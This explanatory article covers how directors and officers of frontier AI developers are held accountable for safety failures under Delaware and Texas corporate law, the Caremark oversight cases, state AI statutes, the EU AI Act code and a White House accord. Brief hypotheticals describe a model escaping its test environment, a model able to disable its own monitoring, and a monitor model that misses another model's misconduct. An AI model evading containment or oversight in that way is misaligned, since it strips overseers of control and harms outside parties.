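# Accountability of boards for safety failures at frontier AI developers

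## Who runs a frontier AI developer and what counts as a safety failure

Board accountability for AI safety is a subject in corporate law and AI governance. It concerns the people who govern frontier AI developers and the consequences they face when their company fails to keep its AI systems safe. A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Examples include OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google, Meta and the rocket company SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's AI firm xAI in February 2026. A safety failure is a decision, omission or false statement by such a company that lets its AI systems cause serious harm or create an unacceptable risk of it.

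These developers are American corporations, and state law sets most of the rules on who governs them. A company chooses the state where it incorporates, and that state's law governs relations among its shareholders, directors and officers wherever it does business. Most large American companies choose Delaware, whose Court of Chancery specialises in corporate disputes and decides them without a jury. SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024.

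### How a company divides power

Shareholders own the company's stock. They elect the directors and vote on a few large matters, such as a merger or a change to the charter (the company's founding document), but they do not manage the business. The directors form the board, which appoints the company's leaders, approves its budget and major transactions, and supervises management. Officers are the senior executives, such as the chief executive and the chief financial officer, who run the company day to day. In an AI company, the officers normally decide which model to train and which tests it must pass. The board can demand to see the test results and can replace the officers if the results do not satisfy it.

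One person may hold several of these positions, and investors often bargain for board seats. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how venture capital firms usually buy a large block of shares in a young technology company, take seats on its board, and use those seats to influence the hiring and firing of senior management.

Several frontier developers depart from the ordinary pattern. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, describes a charter under which only the holders of a majority of the ten-vote Class B shares can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman. Musk holds most of those shares himself, and the board lacks the power to dismiss him, which is the power boards elsewhere rely on most. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the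 company, elects and removes a majority of the directors. The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, and would have to act through the directors it chooses.

OpenAI and Anthropic are also public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. The table is current as of December 2026, except that the places of incorporation and voting majorities for Google and Meta date from 2025.

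| Developer | Place of incorporation | Listed or private | Public benefit corporation | Who can replace the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delaware | Private | Yes | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit |
| Anthropic | Delaware | Listed, November 2026 | Yes | The Long-Term Benefit Trust for a majority of seats; for the rest, shareholders, among whom seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes |
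| Google (parent company Alphabet) | Delaware | Listed | No | Shareholders; Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a narrow majority of the votes |
| Meta | Delaware | Listed | No | Shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes |
| SpaceX (parent company of xAI's business) | Texas | Listed, June 2026 | No | Shareholders; Elon Musk holds about 82% of the votes |

The evidence behind the rows is uneven. The SpaceX row is based on the company's filing and its *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026), which gave 12 June as the expected first day of trading. The Anthropic row is based on press accounts of its prospectus, chiefly Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* and, for the remaining board seats, The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* confirms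 that Anthropic went public before OpenAI and that both are public benefit corporations. OpenAI's Foundation has had the right to appoint and remove the company's directors since a restructuring in October 2025. Alphabet and Meta each have two classes of voting shares, which The Next Web (2026) calls common among large American technology companies.

### What directors and officers owe

Directors and officers owe fiduciary duties, legal duties to act with care and loyalty on behalf of the company and its shareholders. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and deliberate before they decide. Directors who approve a model's release without opening the test results they were given have probably breached this duty. Delaware courts require gross negligence to find a breach, so an ordinary lapse of attention is not enough.

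The duty of loyalty requires directors and officers to act in good faith and to put the company's interests ahead of their own. A director breaches it by steering the company into a contract for computing power with a supplier that she secretly owns.

Judges apply both duties through the business judgment rule. A court presumes that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company, and it will not second-guess their decision unless the plaintiff rebuts that presumption. If directors with no personal stake read their testers' warnings, heard the case for delay and released the model anyway, a Delaware judge would not ask whether the release was wise. The usual justification is that judges know less about business than directors do and review decisions in hindsight. Shareholders also want boards to take risks, and directors would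 take too few if they were personally liable for every risk that failed.

The presumption has limits. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held the directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, grossly negligent for approving the company's sale after a meeting of about two hours, without seeing any written terms. Delaware's legislature responded the next year by allowing exculpation, a charter clause that frees directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under such a clause, directors who carelessly skimmed a safety report before voting would owe no damages, even if a shareholder proved gross negligence. Since 2022, Delaware companies have been able to extend the clause to senior officers, but only against claims that shareholders bring in their own right, so a careless officer can still be sued on the company's behalf.

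In a derivative suit, a shareholder brings a claim that belongs to the company, and any damages go to the company. If an officer's recklessness costs a developer a billion-dollar settlement, a shareholder may sue the officer to recover the money for the company. Because the board normally decides whether the company should sue, the shareholder must first ask it to act, or show that asking would be futile because too many directors could not judge the matter impartially. Most derivative suits that fail do so at this stage, before the shareholder has obtained internal documents through the court.

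Texas gives directors more protection at each of these points. Its statute writes the business judgment presumption into law for listed companies. A claimant against SpaceX's directors must rebut that presumption, prove a breach of duty, and prove that the breach involved fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's legal powers or a knowing violation of law. SpaceX's charter exculpates officers as well as directors, and the exceptions that SpaceX lists do not include suits on the company's behalf. SpaceX also bars anyone with less than 3% of its shares from bringing a derivative suit, whereas Delaware sets no minimum shareholding. Fortune (2026) described the 3% rule as close to absurd. Based on the share count in the company's filing, 3% is about 392 million shares, worth roughly $53 billion at the offering price. Shareholders may pool their holdings, but few combinations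 of investors could reach the threshold.

### Accountability, liability, responsibility and blame

Accountability means having to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose a consequence. The consequence may be a court judgment, dismissal, a pay cut or the loss of a seat at the next election. Liability is narrower because it covers only legal obligations to pay or bear some other penalty, which a court or regulator can enforce. Responsibility comes with a job and exists before anything goes wrong. Blame is a moral judgment that anyone can pass, and it may have no effect.

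Responsibility, blame, liability and accountability for a single accident can fall on different parties. Suppose an engineer misconfigures the sealed environment in which a developer tests its models, and a model gets out and damages another firm's servers. The head of security was responsible for the environment, newspapers blame the engineer, and the developer is liable to the other firm. The directors are accountable only if someone with power over them asks why they never requested a report on containment, and can act if the answer is poor.

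OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 is the best-known case of accountability without a court. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly 670 of about 700 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless Altman returned and the directors resigned. Fan and Nguyen recount that within five days Altman was chief executive again and a new board was in place, with only one of the directors who had dismissed him. After the board held Altman accountable, employees and an investor with no vote on its membership held the board accountable.

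*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, uses the term "superstakeholders" for groups like these, which have a large stake in a company's future profits and are hard to replace. It argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected their missions from shareholders but not from staff and suppliers with the same interest in profit. The 2023 episode only partly supports this view, because the board's stated complaint was about candour rather than any particular safety decision, and the employees who signed the letter rejected the claim that OpenAI was moving too fast. The episode does show that a board's formal power to dismiss a chief executive can fail within a week when the workforce sides with him.

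### Three kinds of safety failure

A developer's testers might warn that a new model gives dangerous help to people planning cyberattacks. The directors might read and discuss the warning but make the bad decision to approve the release because a competitor is about to launch. If attacks follow, the duty of care governs the directors' conduct, and the business judgment rule will probably end the case. Even if a shareholder overcomes the rule, exculpation removes the damages. The analysis changes if a director stood to gain from the launch in a way that other shareholders did not, because the duty of loyalty then applies. It also changes if the directors knew that the release was illegal, because Delaware law does not allow a board to break the law for profit.

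In a failure to supervise, the directors never ask whether the company can contain its models during testing, and nobody tells them. The business judgment rule gives them little protection because it covers decisions, and they made none. The oversight duty applies instead, requiring directors to set up a system for reporting on central risks and to respond to its warnings. Delaware courts treat that duty as part of the duty of loyalty, so exculpation does not cover a breach, but a shareholder must prove bad faith, which is much harder than proving carelessness.

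The boundary between these two failures depends on what information reached the directors. A court will treat the release as a board decision if the directors received and weighed the testers' warning. If the company had no channel for getting the warning to them, the same release is evidence of a failure to supervise.

A safety failure can be a false statement, such as a company's announcement that outside experts test every model before release when no such testing takes place. The law that applies depends on who relied on the claim. Directors who knowingly mislead their own shareholders breach the duty of loyalty. Investors who relied on the claim when buying shares can sue under federal securities law, which a state-law exculpation clause does not override. That law is strictest for the registration statement a company files before selling shares to the public, as SpaceX and Anthropic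 both did in 2026. Under the Securities Act of 1933, directors can be personally liable for a material falsehood in that document even if they did not intend it, unless they prove that they investigated with reasonable care. Customers and regulators have remedies under consumer protection and AI safety laws, mostly against the company itself. If an officer deceived the board, the officer is the one in breach.

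Directors can therefore face more legal risk from promising safeguards than from lacking them. A board that carelessly approves a weak containment system and says nothing about containment can rely on the business judgment rule and exculpation, but it may lose both protections if it describes the system falsely to investors.

### Harm to people outside the company

Directors owe these duties mainly to the company and its shareholders, but a safety failure may harm others. A hospital that loses its records to an AI-assisted attack can sue the developer for negligence, but it cannot bring a derivative suit or sue the directors for breaching their duty of care. The directors' legal duties cover the hospital's loss mainly insofar as it costs the company money in damages, fines or lost business.

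In an example from outside frontier AI, Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who had raised the issue at annual meetings, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. A derivative suit over that settlement would seek to recover the money for Meta. Any injury to the children would matter as the cause of the company's loss, and the children would receive nothing from the suit.

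Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality, and the conventional remedy is for government to make the company pay it. *Amoral Drift* sets out two objections to this remedy from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. Regulation never captures every such cost, and some harms are cheaper to prevent than to repair, as when a power company leaves coal unburned instead of scrubbing the pollution from the air. Both objections apply to AI models, so much depends on the judgment of the people who decide whether to release one. The business judgment rule protects that judgment partly because shareholders chose to bear the company's risks and can spread their money across other investments, but the people a model harms did not choose to bear those risks.

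Public benefit status narrows the gap by requiring directors to consider outsiders. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that it might make decisions that conflict with their financial interests. Outsiders still have no right under corporate law to sue the directors if a decision goes against them. At an ordinary corporation, directors could lawfully approve a release with a large expected profit and a small chance of catastrophe for outsiders, provided that they informed themselves, had no conflict of interest, broke no other law and honestly believed that the company would benefit overall.

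## The duty of directors to oversee the company

Directors can breach their duties by failing to find out what their company is doing. Delaware lawyers call the duty to oversee the company the Caremark duty, after a health care company that paid doctors under consulting and research contracts. Some of those doctors prescribed Caremark's products to patients on federal health programmes, and federal law forbids paying for such referrals. After a four-year investigation, the company pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid a total of about $250 million to governments and private parties. Shareholders brought a derivative suit to recover the money from the directors.

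The main precedent, *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* (1963), favoured the directors. The Delaware Supreme Court held that directors with no cause for suspicion need not run a "corporate system of espionage" to find wrongdoing. William Allen read that precedent narrowly in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996). He reasoned that directors could trust their employees to be honest, but still had to satisfy themselves that the company had a reporting system able to bring them important information in time.

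Caremark's directors had done this. The company had internal audits, a board ethics committee, written rules on contracts with doctors, and legal advice that the contracts were lawful. Allen saw a "very low probability" that a court would find a breach, and he approved a settlement that brought the company no money. The shareholders' lawyers had first asked the executives on the board to give up stock options. The final settlement instead provided for board resolutions and a new compliance committee.

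### Two routes to liability

The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach ten years later. Writing for the court in *Stone v. Ritter*, Holland (2006) held that directors are liable if they utterly failed to set up any reporting system or controls, or if they set up a system and then consciously failed to monitor it. In practice, the second usually means that they ignored the system's warnings. This section calls the two grounds for liability a missing-system claim and an ignored-warning claim.

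*Stone* shows that directors can meet the test despite serious compliance failures at their company. Two men used accounts at AmSouth, a bank in the southeastern United States, to run a Ponzi scheme. At least one employee suspected something illegal, but the bank did not file the suspicious activity reports required by federal law on time, and it paid $50 million in fines and penalties. Federal regulators found that its anti-money-laundering programme lacked adequate board oversight. The court still ruled for the directors, because AmSouth had a reporting system and nothing suggested that they knew it was failing. The bank had a compliance department of nineteen professionals, its compliance officer briefed the board every year, and a board committee reviewed the programme every quarter. The shareholders conceded that no warning had reached the directors.

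Both kinds of claim require bad faith, and here directors act in bad faith only if they know they are not doing their job. Holland reasoned that a director who knows she has a duty to act and deliberately does nothing cannot honestly believe she is serving the company, so her inaction is disloyal even if she gains nothing from it.

Exculpation covers directors who merely skim a quarterly safety report and miss a warning that a model can disable its own monitoring. If they understood the warning, knew they had to respond, and dropped it from the agenda to protect a launch date, they would have acted in bad faith, and exculpation would not protect them.

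Directors seldom leave written evidence that they are neglecting their duties, so a shareholder has to ask the court to infer it. Courts rarely drew that inference for more than a decade after *Stone*.

### Boards that did not ask

In 2013, Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker incorporated in Delaware, had five positive tests for listeria, a bacterium that can cause fatal food poisoning. It had ten more in 2014. Managers knew of the results, and state and federal inspectors had been reporting dirty conditions at the plants since 2009. The board's minutes for 2014 do not mention listeria. The directors heard only that an outside sanitation audit "went well". In early 2015 the company's products made eight people ill, three of whom died. Blue Bell recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its workforce.

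In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed the suit against the directors to proceed. The board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety, and no rule requiring managers to pass safety reports up to it. The directors replied that the company followed food regulations, gave employees safety manuals and hired auditors, and that managers regularly briefed the board on operations. Strine answered that the compliance measures showed managers dealing with regulators, and that if briefings on operations were enough, no board could ever fail the test, since every company's board receives them. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company that sold little except ice cream, and a court could infer bad faith from the board's lack of any effort to monitor it.

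The court decided only that the shareholder's allegations, if true, would establish a breach. It did not raise the standard of care, and a board that makes an honest but poor attempt at oversight still meets it. In practice, the ruling made neglect of a company's central risk evidence of the directors' state of mind. A frontier AI developer whose only product is its models depends on their safety much as Blue Bell depended on clean ice cream.

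Later in 2019 the Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to an ignored-warning claim. Clovis Oncology was a small drug company with no products on the market, and its prospects depended on an experimental lung cancer drug. The rules of the drug's clinical trial counted a tumour as shrinking only if a later scan confirmed the result. Managers gave investors and regulators higher success rates by including unconfirmed results. When the true figures emerged, the company lost about 70% of its market value. Citing reports from the board's own reporting system, the shareholders alleged that the directors knew the trial's rules, were told that managers were not following them, and did nothing.

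Boeing's directors faced both kinds of claim. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. According to The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021), Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn found that the complaint supported a claim that the board had no means of overseeing safety before the first crash and ignored warnings between the crashes. Boeing had no board committee responsible for aircraft safety, and the board received no regular safety reports. The shareholders alleged that directors treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem and did not ask whether the aircraft should keep flying.

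### Boeing's second case

The directors settled, and Boeing created an Aerospace Safety Committee of independent directors, required regular reports to that committee and the full board, and promised to keep at least three directors with relevant technical or safety experience. Shareholders sued again after a panel covering an unused doorway blew off a Boeing 737 at 15,000 feet on 5 January 2024. Workers had removed four bolts to repair some rivets and had not put the bolts back or recorded their removal.

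Zurn (2026) dismissed the second suit, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, on 13 August 2026. The safety committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years, and the board had discussed safety at every meeting. Directors had received reports about defective supplier parts, inexperienced workers, debris left inside aircraft and poor recordkeeping, along with management's plans to fix each problem. The shareholders called these reports dozens of red flags, but Zurn found that they did not alert directors to continuing violations of law or to a risk of serious harm to the company that required them to act. Many of the reports were unrelated to the missing bolts.

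The two Boeing cases are the closest thing Delaware has to a controlled comparison, because the same judge assessed the same company's oversight of the same subject as it stood before and after a reform. The reform protected the directors from liability but did not prevent a dangerous manufacturing error, and federal regulators later alleged 97 instances of noncompliance at Boeing and its supplier. A well-documented committee is therefore good evidence that directors tried to oversee safety, but weaker evidence that the product is safe.

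The ruling also narrows what counts as a warning. A board that hears about a general weakness and accepts management's plan to correct it has responded, even if the plan fails. Zurn quoted an earlier case against McDonald's directors, in which the court held that the business judgment rule normally protects a director's choice of response. A shareholder's claim is therefore strongest when the board received a specific warning and did nothing.

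When a company uses AI to monitor itself, the software may fail to warn of a problem. In *Algorithmic Oversight*, Pierluigi Matera accepts that directors cannot consciously disregard a signal that never appears, but he argues that signs of a faulty monitor are themselves red flags. Examples include alert rates that stay flat for no clear reason and whistleblower complaints that the software missed. No Delaware court has yet decided a case on this theory, though it fits the existing test. Under the theory, if a developer uses one model to monitor another, evidence that the monitor misses misconduct would be a red flag even if its reports were clean.

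### Officers

In January 2023 the Court of Chancery held that officers owe the oversight duty too. The case concerned David Fairhurst, the global head of human resources at McDonald's, whom shareholders accused of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment and of harassing employees himself. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster reasoned that officers owe the same duties as directors and are often best placed to notice a problem. Their duty normally covers their own area of work, so a head of security, for example, must set up reporting on security.

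Officers must also report warnings upward. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2024 Caremark Developments* adds that officers may have to report an especially serious warning even if it falls outside their area. This duty matters most when information doesn't reach the board, as happened at Blue Bell. A developer's head of safety who learned that a model had escaped its test environment and deliberately kept this from the board could be liable even if the directors were not liable because they knew nothing about it.

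Liability still requires bad faith, and the shareholder must show that the board could not decide impartially whether to sue. The claims against McDonald's directors failed in March 2023 because the directors had responded to the warnings that reached them. Matera notes that the extension of the oversight duty to officers "remains debated".

### Breaking the law and taking risks

Most successful oversight claims involve a company that broke the law, and Delaware courts are strictest when directors break it on purpose. In 2010, an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Shareholders alleged that the board had let managers treat safety law as an obstacle to production. In 2011 Strine, then a trial judge, thought the claims were strong enough to survive dismissal, though he refused to block the company's sale. He wrote that a director who knowingly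 has the company break the law for profit is disloyal, however large the profit. This rule would apply to a developer's board that skipped a legally required test because the fine was smaller than the cost of delay.

Courts treat lawful risks differently from illegal conduct. Citigroup lost billions of dollars on securities backed by subprime mortgages, and its shareholders argued that the directors had ignored clear signs of trouble in the housing market. Chancellor William Chandler dismissed the oversight claims in 2009 because the warnings concerned bad investments rather than illegal conduct. He thought monitoring such risks was "fundamentally different" from monitoring compliance with the law.

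The SolarWinds case, *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), extended this reasoning to a security failure. Hackers hid malicious code in an update to the company's network software, and thousands of customers installed the update. Shareholders alleged that the board had not discussed cybersecurity for about two years before the attack. Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock accepted that cybersecurity was mission critical for such a company, but he dismissed the suit because the directors had broken no law and had not acted in bad faith. He reasoned that how much to spend on stopping outside criminals is a business judgment unless a statute or regulation sets a requirement. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the ruling in 2023.

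*Bingle* undercuts some of the advice boards now receive about AI. Patrick Meson, a lawyer at a New York investment bank, argued in June 2026 that a decision to build or deploy AI is itself "a Caremark event". He is right that directors of a company that depends on AI would be unwise to have no reporting on it. But a risk can be mission critical without being a legal risk, and a shareholder has no Delaware precedent for holding directors liable when there has been no legal violation.

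Zurn repeated the distinction in August 2026, describing business risks as "shades of gray" and legal compliance as "black and white". But compliance can also be uncertain. Caremark had told investors that the law on payments to doctors was unclear, and its lawyers had approved the contracts that led to the prosecution. Business risk and legal compliance differ in degree, and the courts use the distinction mainly to stay out of decisions they think directors are better placed to make. Statutes on AI safety will affect how far the duty reaches, because each requirement turns part of a developer's business risk into a question of legal compliance.

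### Should the duty cover lawful catastrophe?

A frontier AI developer might cause enormous harm without breaking any rule written for AI. Glasscock left open a slim possibility that directors could be liable in such a case. He wrote that no Delaware court had imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor business risk, but that he could imagine an "extreme hypothetical" in which directors acted in bad faith. *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, from Harvard's Safra Center for Ethics, argues that AI could create such a situation because some of its risks are so severe.

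The original opinions offer some support. Allen described a reporting system that would inform the board about the company's legal compliance and business performance. Strine wrote in *Marchand* that directors must monitor the company's operations and finances as well as its compliance with the law. Neither opinion limited the duty to illegal acts, although both cases involved breaches of regulation.

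Courts defer to directors on risk partly because shareholders can diversify. John Armour and Jeffrey Gordon pointed out in *Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value* (2014) that this reasoning fails when one firm's collapse damages the whole economy, as a large bank's can, because a diversified investor's other investments then lose value too. The same would be true of an AI accident that shut down power grids or payment systems.

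Chandler replied in *Citigroup* that courts would end up judging business decisions. Suppose a board lawfully releases a model after its experts put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a thousand. If the catastrophe happened, a judge deciding whether the directors acted properly would have to say what chance is acceptable, when hindsight made the danger look obvious. Allen gave another reason for the high standard, which is that it makes capable people more willing to join boards.

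This reply is strong against a duty to avoid catastrophic risks but weaker against a duty to learn about them. When directors are accused of having no reporting system, the judge asks whether they made any honest effort to receive information, and can answer without deciding whether the release was wise. If the directors of an AI company never arranged to hear about dangers that its own researchers considered catastrophic, holding them liable would still leave every informed decision to the board. A duty to learn about such risks would have only a modest benefit, since a board could comply by creating a committee and listening to its reports. The duty would also be hard to confine, because almost every large corporate loss looks like a central risk afterwards.

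### How a claim proceeds

A shareholder who suspects a failure of oversight usually begins by asking for the company's records. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation statute lets shareholders inspect them for a proper purpose, which includes investigating possible wrongdoing. The Blue Bell shareholder obtained board minutes this way, and his best evidence was that they didn't mention listeria. Records can also help the defence. The Boeing shareholders obtained many board papers before suing in 2024, and Zurn relied on them to find that the board had been attentive.

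Delaware's legislature narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records in March 2025. They can now see mainly formal records, such as minutes and directors' meeting materials, and are less likely to obtain emails. This makes it harder to discover that a director received a warning informally.

The shareholder then files a derivative complaint, which must allege specific facts showing that a demand on the board would have been futile. Typically this means showing that at least half the directors face a substantial likelihood of liability or are too close to someone who does. The court considers each claim and each director separately. Zurn dismissed the second Boeing suit at this stage.

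Directors' personal loyalties can determine whether a shareholder's claims go forward. The claims against Blue Bell's managers initially failed because the shareholder needed to show that directors holding eight of the board's fifteen votes could not be impartial, and the trial judge found this for only seven. The Delaware Supreme Court found that an eighth, the retired finance chief W.J. Rankin, could not be impartial either. He owed his career to the family that ran the company, and that family had led a campaign to name a college building after him. Directors with long personal ties to an AI company's founder would be open to the same challenge.

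If the complaint survives, the shareholder can question directors under oath and search internal documents, and the defendants have a strong reason to settle. Blue Bell's case settled for $60 million. The first Boeing case settled for the governance reforms and $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid to the company. A court must approve any settlement, because the shareholder is giving up a claim that belongs to the company.

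Hardly any oversight claims reach trial. One involving Facebook did in July 2025, seven years after shareholders first sued over the harvesting of users' data by the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Facebook had promised the Federal Trade Commission in 2012 that it would protect users' privacy, and it paid a $5 billion penalty in 2019 for breaking that promise. The shareholders alleged that Mark Zuckerberg and other directors and officers had knowingly let the company break it, and they sought more than $8 billion on the company's behalf. The parties settled on the second day of trial, before Zuckerberg testified. The settlement, made public later that year, was $190 million, less than 4% of the federal penalty.

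## What AI safety laws and agreements ask of the board

The oversight duty is strongest where a company has broken the law, so its strength depends largely on what the law requires of a frontier AI developer. California, New York and Illinois have passed the first American statutes on catastrophic AI risk, and the European Union regulates the same companies when they offer models there. The statutes place almost every duty on the company and let it decide what its directors do. In September 2026 six companies also signed a voluntary, unenforceable accord with the White House that gives their boards a specific job.

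### The three state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Most of its duties fall on a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must write, publish and comply with a safety framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident of a listed kind. The listed kinds include a model giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or evading its developer's control.

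The framework must cover ten subjects, including outside testing, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using a model inside the company. Another is internal governance, which requires the company to describe the practices that ensure it carries out the rest of the framework. The act does not require a board committee, a safety officer or a vote of the directors, so a process in which a vice president has the final say could satisfy it.

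A developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use. The developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith.

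AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archive copy of the act, includes the only provision that mentions directors. The company must give employees who work on the risk of critical incidents a way to report dangers and violations anonymously. At least once a quarter, it must share those reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses of wrongdoing. The act's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state attorney general can seek, does not apply to the duty to share reports. That duty is in a separate chapter, which employees can enforce in court.

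New York's RAISE Act follows the same pattern. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident. Legislators dropped an audit requirement and whistleblower protections that were in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

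New York's law differs more from California's in enforcement. According to the law firm Davis Polk, enforcement is split between the attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the department also has broad power to write rules. It could use that power to specify internal governance in more detail than either legislature did.

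Illinois's SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the annual audits begin in 2028. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if danger is imminent, and face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to the technology vendor Carahsoft (2026). Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the act, and members of the public cannot sue under it.

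### California's rules for auditors

Two California laws of 9 September 2026 regulate the people who check AI companies. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state from 2029. An auditor may not review its own earlier work or accept a job where a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. SB 813 creates a voluntary tier of state-certified verifiers. Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, but under one of them an audit can help reduce a company's liability for harm, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026).

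On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered his officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year. His order also raises the possibility of placing verifiers inside frontier AI companies. For now, a California board can lawfully decide against an audit, but a large developer operating in Illinois will need one there.

### The European Union's AI Act and its code of practice

The AI Act regulates a model's provider, the company that develops it and puts it on the European market. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models cover those with "systemic risk", which a model is presumed to have if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must test such a model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and in August 2026 the European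 Commission gained the power to fine providers that breach them. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could therefore be fined up to $600 million, compared with up to $1 million for a violation in California.

A company can show that it complies by following a code of practice that independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025. The code's safety chapter is more specific than the American statutes about who should do what:

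- A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another suitable independent body oversees the company's management of systemic risk.
- Executives who run research or product development are responsible for the risks their work creates.
- At least one executive who does not run those activities supports and monitors the management of risk.
- Someone such as the head of internal audit gives the overseeing body assurance that the process works.

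This arrangement prevents the board from hearing about a model's safety only from the executive who wants to release it. It also makes it harder for anyone involved to claim afterwards that safety was somebody else's job. The code still allows a company to give oversight to a body other than its board. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025, while xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta refused to sign. Meta is still subject to the act and has to show by other means that it complies.

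### The White House accord

President Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control in the accord. Each company monitors its models during training and use, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks the monitoring. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the outside reviewer, and ensures that the company fixes any problems they find.

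*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The accord does not set a common testing method or appoint a common auditor. Its text leaves open the possibility of making its steps law later.

On 3 December the signatories met administration officials and agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that the companies would form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The commitment about directors is weaker, as the companies "will aim to" have the board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance with the accord.

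A company that lies about keeping a voluntary promise can face legal consequences. Suppose a developer announces that its board committee reviews every audit, but the committee has never met. If the announcement is material to how the company manages catastrophic risk, it could violate SB 53's ban on false statements. Investors who relied on it might also have a securities claim.

The table shows the position in December 2026.

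| Instrument | Who bears the duty | Role of the board | Who enforces it | Largest penalty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developer | Receives employees' safety reports every quarter | Attorney general; employees for the whistleblower rules | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Developer | Left to the company, subject to future rules | Attorney general and Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 2027 |
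| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Left largely to the company | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Auditors and verifiers | None | Government Operations Agency runs registration and certification | None for a developer without an audit | Certification by 2028, registration from 2029; some dates may move forward |
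| EU AI Act | Provider of the model | Left to the company | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Companies that sign | A board committee or other independent body oversees systemic risk | Commission, through the AI Act | None of its own | 2025 |
| White House accord | Companies that sign | An independent committee receives reports and ensures that problems are fixed | Nobody | None | September 2026; first deadlines in December |

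### Can any of these penalise a director?

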